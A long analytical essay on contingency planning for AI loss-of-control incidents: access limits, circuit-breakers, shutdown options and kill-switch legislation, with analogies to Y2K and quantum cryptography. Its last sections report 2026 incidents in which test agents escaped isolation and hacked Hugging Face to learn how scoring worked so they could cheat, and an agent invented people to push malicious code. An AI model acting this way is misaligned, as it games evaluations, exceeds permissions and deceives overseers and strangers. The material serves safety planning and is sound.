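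The grading gives each of the 12 scenarios a single figure for both severity and persistence, so the second measure adds no information. A short, ruinous market crash and a milder fault that takes years to fix could have the same score on both. The logarithmic scale also shrinks the differences between scenarios, since a disaster 18,000 times as costly as another scores only 29 points more. Stix and colleagues accept that economic damage is an imperfect measure and invite others to improve on it.

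All 12 scenarios are national disasters or worse, so they do not help planners prepare for minor incidents, which responders will probably face first. Stix and colleagues also do not estimate how likely any scenario is, so planners cannot set priorities from the grading alone.

### Limiting what a system can reach

Researchers don't yet understand well which abilities and tendencies would lead an AI system to escape control. Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on things that people can decide before anything goes wrong:

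- The *deployment context* is the system's task and surroundings. They ask whether the setting is high-stakes, as in critical infrastructure or the military, and whether a failure could spread to other systems.
- *Affordances* are the tools and resources available to the system, such as an email account. They advise removing any that the task does not require.
- *Permissions* are what the system may do with those tools. They advise granting the minimum.

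Suppose a company uses an AI agent to process invoices. The agent needs to read invoices and prepare payments but not create user accounts, so the company could withhold that permission. It might also require a person to approve any payment above $1,000. If the agent malfunctions or an attacker takes it over, the most it can send in one payment without approval is $1,000. The company would also need to limit the daily total, because otherwise the agent could make a thousand such payments.

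Security teams already apply this rule, known as least privilege, to employees and ordinary software. It works whether the cause is misalignment, a bug or a criminal, so the company can justify it without estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. But it slows work, because someone has to approve the payments. Stix and colleagues also warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access.

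They expect commercial and strategic pressure to push companies instead to give AI systems more access in more important settings. They argue that society will probably eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have or could acquire enough access to cause loss of control if something triggered it. Misalignment could trigger it, and so could an ordinary malfunction, which nobody can rule out even if researchers solve alignment. They conclude that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever.

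This prediction is plausible, but it is a weak guide to urgency because it has no date, and almost any hazard with a small, steady yearly probability will occur eventually. The more useful conclusion is that safeguards must be permanent if the danger is. Stix and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, tests designed around specific threats, limits on what systems can affect, rules on where companies may use them, and emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

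### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's framework covers only catastrophic cases in which prevention has failed and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A response plan is useless once control is impossible to regain, so preparation has to keep such cases from arising. The response plans are for cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly, and they depend on whether the system is working against the people trying to stop it.

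In an *accidental* incident, nothing is trying to defeat the responders. For example, many AI systems might drain a financial market of money by reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene. The remedy is a circuit-breaker, an automatic measure that separates the systems until people have investigated. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have circuit-breakers. In March 2020, US exchanges halted all trading for 15 minutes on four separate days after steep falls in share prices.

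In an *adversarial* incident, an AI system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to what the responders do. Gruetzemacher recommends a ladder of increasingly severe measures, an idea from nuclear strategy, with more senior officials authorising each step. Responders keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because a system they have only contained could start again when they lift the restrictions.

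Gruetzemacher groups the measures into three classes:

| Class | Effect on infrastructure | Accidental incidents | Adversarial incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little, and no more than one facility | Automatic shut-offs, speed limits on decisions, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Serious restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, loss of computing power, international action |
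| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns coordinated across many countries | Shutdown of power and production |

The cheapest measures are the best suited to being automatic, because triggering them by mistake costs the least. Suppose a circuit-breaker pauses one data centre for an hour, at a cost of $2 million, and trips by mistake ten times a year. The mistakes cost $20 million a year, so if the breaker would prevent $1 billion of damage in a real incident, it breaks even at one real incident every 50 years. An automatic breaker that shut down a country's power, at a cost of $100 billion, would cost an average of $5 billion a year even if it tripped by mistake only once every 20 years. Gruetzemacher therefore considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, except perhaps where people have lost the ability to act in any other way.

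A circuit-breaker should also fail safe, meaning that tampering with it disconnects the system. This prevents a rogue system from disabling the breaker and continuing to run, but it makes the breaker an easy target for a saboteur who only wants to cause an outage.

The distinction between accidental and adversarial incidents is sensible in principle but may be hard to apply. Gruetzemacher does not explain how responders would tell the two apart, and acknowledges that this is a serious gap. A system hiding its intentions might make its actions look like a fault, and responders who were fooled would reset the circuit-breaker too soon. The accidental category also includes dependence on AI that builds up over years as people lose the skills to manage without it. A circuit-breaker does little about that, and could make matters worse by suddenly withdrawing services that nobody can replace.

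### Shutting down networks and power

The most drastic measures could do as much harm as the incident. According to Gruetzemacher, a Class 2 shutdown would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. A network outage lasting days could break supply chains. Gruetzemacher's rule is to use a measure only if the incident's damage is at least roughly as large as the damage the measure would do.

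The rule is incomplete, because officials will not know whether the alarm is real or whether the measure will work. Suppose that cutting a region's networks would cost $20 billion. A real incident would do another $200 billion of damage, and the cut would prevent half of it. Then:

break-even probability that the alarm is real = $20 billion ÷ $100 billion = 20%

If there is a 10% chance that the alarm is real, officials should look for a less damaging measure than the cut, even though the incident might do ten times as much damage.

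Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, another RAND paper, examines even more extreme measures. It assumes that a rogue AI is spreading around the world and threatens human welfare and the survival of the US government. Vermeer considers three responses that the United States might in theory carry out quickly and alone:

- **An electromagnetic pulse.** Nuclear explosions in space would damage electronics on the ground. Nobody can know how well this would work against data centres without trying it, since buildings provide some shielding. It could wreck the power grid, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.
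- **A global internet shutdown.** The internet has no single off switch, and many organisations in different countries would have to act together. A capable AI might find other routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt for it without the internet.
- **AI tools that fight the rogue AI.** These might compete with it for computing power or find and delete it. They would be more precise than the other options, but their designs are speculative and they might themselves escape control.

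Vermeer concludes that none of these global measures is likely to be reliable, that governments should coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing such a scenario matters most. The paper doesn't cover local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, but Vermeer thinks they would probably be better wherever responders know which machines to target. Early detection is therefore especially valuable. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a system escapes but before it spreads, when it still depends on computers that people can identify.

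Gruetzemacher is somewhat more hopeful and argues that a partial network shutdown could still disrupt a rogue system. But the two assessments are not fully independent, because Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper.

Even the threat of extinction does not automatically justify a drastic measure. Suppose a Class 2 shutdown would do $50 trillion of damage, a little less than half of what the world produces in a year, and would have a 50% chance of preventing extinction. If extinction costs $550 trillion, the top of Apollo's scale, the shutdown breaks even when the threat is about 18% likely to be real. Many people would put a much higher value on humanity's survival, which would lower that threshold. The threshold would rise if the shutdown also crippled the people fighting the AI. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone orders such a measure, but admits that responders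 may not be able to reach it in time.

For this reason, Gruetzemacher emphasizes resilience. Backup power and stocks of food and medicine would reduce the harm from a shutdown. If they halved the damage in the example to $25 trillion, the break-even probability would fall to about 9%, so leaders could act on weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher suggests that resilience could also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because the threat of a shutdown would be more credible. That depends on how such a system would reason, which nobody knows. But the supplies would also be useful in other disasters, so governments can justify at least some of the expense without relying on deterrence.

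Other resilience measures would prevent a rogue system from becoming unstoppable. Power stations could keep physical shut-offs that no computer can override, and robots could require regular human authorisation to keep working. Gruetzemacher calls such measures politically tractable, but building them into equipment across the world would be a huge project, and it is unclear which organisation could run it.

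### What AI companies have promised

Contingency plans need conditions for activating them, and some AI companies have published such conditions in their safety frameworks. Typically, the company commits to adding certain safeguards before it goes further if tests show that a model has reached a certain dangerous ability. Stix and colleagues report that some companies have promised to assess abilities that could help a system "undermine human control", as Google DeepMind puts it. But most of these commitments are voluntary, and the company usually judges for itself whether it has met them.

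Anthropic's 2023 framework went further than most by committing the company to pause if its safeguards became inadequate for its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers of a November 2026 statement criticising the company cited this decision.

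Contingency plans are most valuable when they are expensive to follow, and a company that can withdraw its promise to pause as the relevant danger approaches has given the public little protection. There is still a reasonable argument for dropping such a promise. If five developers each create an equal share of the risk, one that pauses for a year bears the whole cost of its pause but removes at most a fifth of that year's risk, and it may remove much less if its customers move to the other four. A promise to pause only if competitors also do so would cost less to keep, although someone would have to check that they had stopped. A law could bind all the developers at once.

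### Duties in law

Some laws already deal with loss of control. According to Stix and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, includes it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must identify, respond to and report. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are.

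The United States still had no federal framework for AI in July 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the same month. Lieu argues that the federal government has already had to improvise with a trade measure never designed for AI emergencies, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". His reasoning applies the fourth premise of the argument from security to government.

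The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It would work as follows:

1. The company keeps the technical ability to cut off particular users, stop the system from running, or shut it down completely.
2. It reports an incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it.
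3. If the department finds that an incident has occurred, it can order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown.
4. The company carries out the order, preserves the model and its records for investigators, and warns users as far as it can. The department then checks that the company has complied.
5. The company can ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but must obey in the meantime. It can also go to court.

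When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill's measures are similar to Gruetzemacher's ladder but fall almost entirely within Class 0, because the bill gives the department power over an AI company's systems, not over national networks or the power supply.

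Refusing an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. For the smallest companies covered, that is about 15 times what they earn from AI in a day. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it is about 15% of daily revenue, so a very large developer could afford to delay complying for a while.

The bill's definition of an incident is much broader than Gruetzemacher's. It includes any case in which a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. Many such events would count only as deviations on Apollo's scale. A broad definition is reasonable for reports, which take little effort and could reveal early warnings. The proportionality requirement should keep minor incidents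 from leading to a shutdown.

The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so it might not cover an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a security test and hacked another company. But the bill describes one form of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a "controlled environment", so a court might decide that the exclusion ends when a system escapes. Clearer wording would settle the question in advance.

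Fifteen days is also a long time in an emergency. Under the kill-switch bill, the department could issue an order as soon as it found that an incident had occurred, but it might not find out until the company's report arrived. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to notify a US government agency within 24 hours. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" containing claims about its safety. Any event that weakened one of the claims would count as an incident, so developers would report warning signs before anyone was hurt. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause and strengthen defences.

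A company's off switch cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded or that an AI system has made elsewhere. The "AI Kill Switch" bill was still pending in August 2026, when *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) appeared. In October the bill had support from both parties and some in the industry, but no AI regulation was expected to pass soon.

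In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, warned that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. It considered the government too reliant on AI companies' voluntary commitments. According to TIME, the centre wants officials to be able to make companies share information and to restrict public access to AI models during an emergency. It had earlier called for a national incident reporting system so that ministers would not first learn of new harms from the news, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*.

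In a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Jarvis (2026) confirmed that an official register of AI risks includes loss-of-control scenarios. When asked how departments coordinate their preparations for these scenarios, another minister, Narayan (2026), replied that many experts take the possibility seriously and pointed to research by the government's AI Security Institute. Listing and studying the threat are useful, but neither gives officials the authority to act.

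An incident that crosses borders would also need an international response. Researchers at Chatham House suggest that governments draft crisis agreements now and leave the most disputed questions, such as enforcement and who pays, until the agreements need approval. That would make drafting easier, but it would leave the hardest negotiations for the middle of an emergency. The researchers also propose protocols that existing bodies could activate without waiting for states to agree. The Financial Stability Board, for example, already coordinates responses to financial crises and could extend its arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

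### Rehearsals for "the day after"

RAND has rehearsed how the US government might respond to a severe AI incident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the president's most senior national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. The participants discussed what the attack meant for the country, compared possible responses and recommended one to the president.

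AI companies are also planning for severe incidents. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios on 9 October that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately planning for what might follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The planning included worst-case scenarios but focused on the political fallout, especially on educating members of Congress. The executives saw no chance of regulation passing at the time, but wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

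The planners assumed that Democrats would try to shut down AI quickly and would run into difficulties. Much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure, and people can already download many capable models. Curi adds that experts doubt whether anyone could turn off all AI systems.

Preparing for the politics has some value, since legislators who write laws in a panic may write bad ones. But it does not restore a water supply, and companies have an obvious interest in shaping the rules they will have to follow. The companies may also have technical plans that they haven't made public. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable" but help it prepare. Anthropic declined to comment.

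Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. If they are right, such an event is likely, and the case for preparing is much stronger than the argument from security requires. People who work on AI may be unusually worried about it, but they may also know about incidents that outsiders do not. Their forecast has a deadline of October 2027, but judging whether it was right would require a definition of "major event". Apollo's threshold of $1.4 billion in damage could serve as one.

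The parts of these plans differ greatly in how much anyone has tried them:

| Part of the plan | What people have tried | What exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting access and permissions | Security teams have long done this with staff and ordinary software | Limits that hold against an AI system able to manipulate its users |
| Automatic circuit-breakers | Exchanges, power grids and reactors use them | National and international versions for AI systems |
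| Government decisions | RAND's four simulated meetings | The bill's shutdown orders and the powers proposed for the UK |
| Drastic shutdowns | Local power and network cuts for other reasons | Global shutdowns of the kind Vermeer and Gruetzemacher discuss |
| Eliminating a rogue AI | Removing ordinary malware | Tools that hunt for a highly capable system, and ways to confirm that it has gone |

RAND's meetings were tabletop exercises, so they did not test whether a shutdown would work. Developers could test some of the technical steps now at modest cost. For example, a company could move a small group of customers to an earlier model without warning its staff, then measure how long the change took and what stopped working.

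## Past cases of preparing for threats that had not yet occurred

Nobody has yet had to use a contingency plan against a catastrophic AI incident, so evidence on whether such preparation is worthwhile must come from other threats that people prepared for in advance. One was a fault in how computers stored dates, which arrived on schedule and did little harm. Two others, quantum computers that could break today's encryption and a crippling cyberattack on a whole country, have not arrived. A fourth, AI agents acting outside the limits of their tests, happened in July 2026.

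### The year 2000 date fault

Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they would treat 2000 as 1900 or stop working. In the late 1990s people feared that payrolls and payments would fail, and that chips with the same fault in industrial equipment would cut off power and telephones. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored and the World Bank funded, also worried that frightened people would hoard medicines and empty the banks. The threat was unusual because everyone knew the date and engineers could demonstrate the fault, although the damage it would cause was uncertain.

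Nobody knows exactly what the repairs cost. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists estimates from $100 billion to $225 billion for the United States and from $320 billion to $500 billion worldwide. When 2000 began, some credit card companies billed customers twice, some Medicare payments were late, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. None of the hundreds of reported problems caused serious disruption. There were probably more problems than were reported, because companies and governments had no reason to publicize their mistakes. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many in those countries.

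In *Y2K*, the Australian economist John Quiggin recalls that everyone claimed victory after the quiet New Year. They could do so because the quiet was consistent with both a successfully repaired danger and a false alarm. Suppose an observer began by thinking it equally likely that the fault was dangerous and that it was a false alarm. Suppose also that the repairs had a 90% chance of preventing serious trouble from a dangerous fault. Since a false alarm would always lead to a quiet New Year, seeing one should lower the observer's probability of real danger only slightly, from 50% to 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95).

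A country that made no repairs would provide much better evidence. If a dangerous fault gave such a country only a 10% chance of a quiet New Year, then a quiet one should lower the observer's probability that the fault was dangerous to 9%. But if the country had in fact made many repairs without publicity and had staff ready to work by hand, its chance of a quiet New Year might be 60% even with a dangerous fault. A quiet New Year should then lower the probability only to 38%.

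People have long argued about which of these calculations applies to the countries that spent little. The Center compared 50 countries using an index that adjusts spending for the number of automated systems in each. The index ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Officials had warned travellers to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia, yet these countries had no serious trouble either.

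Defenders of the spending offer several explanations. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) points out that poorer countries relied less on computers and were more used to coping with failures. It adds that large companies in Italy and Spain did not ignore the problem, even if their governments said little about it. The Senate committee thought it had underestimated the influence of multinational companies and the amount of work done in the last two months of 1999. Many organisations also set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem.

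Waiting also made the work cheaper. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and experts expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998. It fell to a few pennies because programmers built tools that found and fixed the fault automatically. At three cents a line, a late starter paid a fiftieth of what an early starter had paid at $1.50. That could explain much of the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, but late starters could save this money only because others had started early and shared what they learned.

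Critics think much of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of it was unproductive or misdirected. Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that the market research company IDC put the overspending at $70 billion worldwide. The head of New Zealand's readiness commission replied that IDC had based its comparison on countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on technology. Even if IDC was right, $70 billion is only about a fifth of its own estimate of world spending on Y2K.

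The Senate committee judged that the effort was justified. But both the committee and the Center had urged people to prepare throughout their existence, so they were assessing their own advice. According to a 2009 Slate retrospective, no official body had since investigated whether the money was well spent.

Tests of the chips embedded in equipment may be the most useful evidence from the year 2000 problem. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail because of the date change. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had reduced the forecast to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. People who paid for precautions in 1998 could not have known the later forecast, so the small number of failures does not prove that they were foolish. The change in the forecast suggests, however, that they should have tested a sample of chips earlier. The case for repairing financial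 software was much stronger, because those programs used dates constantly.

Some of the spending had other benefits. Many organisations made their first complete list of the systems they owned, and some scrapped systems they no longer needed. There is also some evidence that contingency plans helped. Countries that had started too late to repair everything relied on working by hand and keeping extra staff on duty, and the Senate committee found that this worked better than expected. However, the faults were minor, so this was a fairly easy test of the plans.

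### Quantum computers and encryption

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that now protects web traffic, bank transfers and software updates. Nobody has built one, but encrypted messages sent today are already at risk, because spies can record them and keep them until such a computer can decrypt them.

Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple rule for deciding when to act. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it will take to switch to new encryption, and *z* the number of years until such a machine exists. An organisation should act now if

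x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years, needs eight years to switch encryption, and expects the machine in 15. The first two numbers add up to 28, well above 15. A record sent with the old encryption in the eighth year must stay secret until year 28, but anyone who copied it can read it from year 15. The hospital is late even if it starts today, since a record sent today will be readable for the last five of its 20 years. A shop that also needs eight years to switch but must protect card numbers for only three can wait four years before it starts.

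The rule's weakness is that nobody knows *z*. One remedy is to estimate a probability instead of a single date. If switching costs the hospital $2 million and the exposure of its records would cost $20 million, switching is justified if there is at least a 10% chance that somebody is storing its traffic and will be able to read it within the 28 years. The hospital still has to guess whether the chance is that high, but this is easier than naming the year.

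Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break widely used encryption have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking one common form, RSA-2048, would take 20 million qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced this to fewer than a million qubits and less than a week. Google researchers estimated in March 2026 that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break another common form, elliptic-curve encryption, within minutes. By comparison, a large IBM chip from 2023 has 1,121 qubits. The estimates fell because researchers found better methods, so *z* can shrink even when nobody builds a bigger machine.

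Governments have set deadlines that assume the move to quantum-resistant encryption will take a long time. NIST published its first three standards for such encryption in August 2024. That November it proposed discouraging federal agencies from using RSA-2048 after 2030 and forbidding it after 2035. Britain's NCSC wants organisations to have a plan by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. In 2024 the White House estimated that the move would cost US federal agencies about $7.1 billion over a decade.

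Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, considers replacing encryption to guard against quantum computers a distraction. He argues that attackers hardly ever break sound encryption, because getting around it with stolen passwords or faulty software is much easier. Engineers who replace working encryption therefore have less time to fix the flaws that criminals use every day. He and Stephan Neuhaus also mocked the published records for quantum factoring, the calculation that would break RSA, by matching them with an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog.

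The joke is a fair criticism of demonstrations that use very small or specially chosen numbers. It is weaker evidence about the future, because a quantum computer needs reliable error correction before it can factor large numbers, and progress on error correction may not show up in factoring records. Gutmann's point about ordinary flaws is stronger. The shop in the example would be foolish to replace its encryption before fixing its passwords, but better passwords won't protect the hospital's records if someone has already copied them in transit.

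New encryption also has its own risks. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for a quantum-resistant standard, in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. Many engineers therefore combine old and new methods, so that an attacker has to break both. Much of the new encryption reaches users through routine updates, and major web browsers already use it by default with sites that support it. A small firm may do best to install those updates and spend its own effort on the flaws Gutmann worries about.

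It may never become clear whether preparing for quantum computers that can break encryption was necessary. The year 2000 problem at least had a known date, but an intelligence agency that built such a computer would have every reason to keep it secret.

### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau warned the US Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". In 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". They feared a surprise attack through computer networks that would cripple a country's power, transport or communications. Spending by governments and companies to prevent such an attack is hard to estimate, because the same defences protect against ordinary criminals.

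No such attack has happened. Joshua Saxe, who started Meta's team for testing the hacking ability of advanced AI models and has since co-founded a security company, discussed why in a 2026 interview with the ChinaTalk podcast and newsletter. He thinks the closest example was probably Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet took enormous skill and money, but its effects were modest compared with those of a war.

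Saxe had no single explanation, but emphasised that people can often run physical equipment by hand, as Ukrainian crews did when hackers cut off the power. He also wondered why anyone had expected hacking to do as much damage as bombing. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, added that Russia has done far more harm to Ukraine's power stations by bombing them than by hacking them. Schneider also thought that the United States and China have good reasons not to attack each other's hospitals and power plants. Saxe replied that this restraint applies in peacetime and might not last in a war.

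The years without an attack are weak evidence, since even a risk of 8% a year would have left about a one-in-20 chance of no attack between 1991 and 2026. The reasons no attack occurred are more informative, because they show what would have to change for the forecast to come true.

AI may be easing a limit on how many cyberattacks a country can run at once. Somebody has to direct each operation, and skilled people are scarce, but one person might direct a large fleet of AI agents. Saxe asks what would have happened if Russia had repeated its attack on the Ukrainian grid in a hundred places while its army was invading. By Saxe's account, AI models can now carry out every step of a cyberattack, though not stealthily, whereas two years earlier they could manage perhaps half of the first step.

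Countries with weaker hacking programmes might gain the most. The best programmes already have talented people working in small teams, so it is unclear how much they would gain from extra labour. A group that has never had such people could now rent or download a substitute.

Saxe also thinks that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. Software companies can search their own code for flaws before they release it, and Google has fixed thousands this way, apparently before attackers used them. AI agents can also watch a network for intruders more closely than a human team can. But a regional hospital group may have only two people looking after its computers, and it will probably be slow to use these tools.

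Saxe assigns "substantial probability" to a future in which cyberattacks decide important events in a war. This belief could be dangerous even if it is wrong. A leader who wants a war might accept an official's promise that a secret cyber weapon will win it, and nobody can test that promise in advance.

Meanwhile, cybercrime, a less dramatic harm, has grown steadily. Saxe cites estimates that it does between $500 billion and $1 trillion of damage a year, and guesses that it has grown by about 10% a year. People who spent the past three decades preparing only for a national catastrophe would have prepared for the wrong threat. Keeping offline backups and manual switches would have prepared them for both.

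### AI agents outside the limits of their tests

Unlike in the other cases, the threat did occur in the July 2026 incidents, though on a small scale. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, but reports no effect on OpenAI's customers.

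OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated with one another without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They seem to have wanted mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat, rather than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, they had misunderstood the scoring, and the attack did not improve their results.

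OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published account, although Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They spent six days at the company and had to rely on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read over a thousand very long records.

One of OpenAI's teams saw some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the next day the company realised that its agents were responsible. Afterwards it paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and moved staff to safety work, at what it calls "significant cost". It has also told staff who receive the most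 severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

In the same month, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of incident during a hacking exercise it gave to seven models, for a total of 122 runs. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic confirms in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused.

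AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its test environment. Its staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. They stopped every run within an hour of the alarm on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI found no resulting harm, which it credits to human caution and ordinary good security. It acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

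It is unclear what the agent thought was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

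#### Whether anyone saw it coming

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that it was an open secret among AI developers that they had long expected such an incident. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues more narrowly that the ability was foreseeable even though the details were not, because several tests had already shown that the best models could find unknown flaws in software and take over realistic networks. But one of the three outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a surprise, and called it "a major warning shot". Experts had predicted the general kind of event, which is enough to justify precautions but not to know when it will happen.

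Saxe told ChinaTalk that stronger isolation and people watching for misbehaviour, both basic and well-known measures, would have prevented the escapes. Saxe blames a culture of long hours and intense competition, in which research teams treated security the way students in a university laboratory do. Anthropic, Meta, AISI and the testing company Irregular also had similar incidents within about a year. In Anthropic's four cases, a configuration mistake had left tests connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access.

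OpenAI's findings largely support Saxe. The company already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably slightly optimistic, because OpenAI ran the check after studying the incident, and the version available in July might have done worse. OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers could make such attacks over 100 times less likely.

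Toner, by contrast, writes that the world's best scientists still do not know how to prevent such incidents. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Saxe is mainly describing how to contain a model that misbehaves. Companies know how to do that fairly well at present, but nobody knows how to train a model that reliably won't try to misbehave. Saxe also includes training methods among the things companies have neglected, but ChinaTalk objects in its closing notes that research on deceptive models mostly identifies the problem and does not yet solve it. It adds that monitoring a model's reasoning could backfire by teaching the model to hide what it is doing. Saxe accepts that containment will become harder as models improve and that today's measures may not be enough in a year.

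#### Sceptical readings

Some people dismissed the Hugging Face attack as advertising. AI and Academia's *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* (2026) gives a careful version of this view. It was written in the first days, when all the information came from companies with an interest in the story. OpenAI's description of "state-of-the-art" abilities made its product look impressive. The author also suspected that human error was partly to blame.

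The suspicion about human error was right. OpenAI's staff had set impossible tasks, left monitoring off and missed early warnings. The advertising theory now seems less likely, though OpenAI may still have enjoyed looking powerful. The company delayed its own research, and the outside investigators, whose only payment was free use of its models, confirmed the main facts about the attack.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collects two other objections from social media. One is that software has no intentions, so there is nothing to fear from it. The other is that the models were only imitating stories about hackers in their training data. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replies that a company under attack will not care where the attacker got the idea. That is a good answer for someone responding to an incident, but the causes matter a great deal when trying to predict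 the next one.

A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious as it explored what it could do. Fortune inferred that the models may not have regarded this as cheating. The later investigation makes that hard to believe, because agents joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task. Some others refused to take part for that reason.

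These incidents are good evidence that AI agents will sometimes break rules and harm strangers to complete a task, but much weaker evidence for the worst loss-of-control scenarios. The agents were pursuing a better score, and people stopped them once they noticed. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that more capable models with the same habit could cause a catastrophe. That may be true, but it is a prediction about future models, and the damage in July was limited.

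### Drawing conclusions from chosen cases

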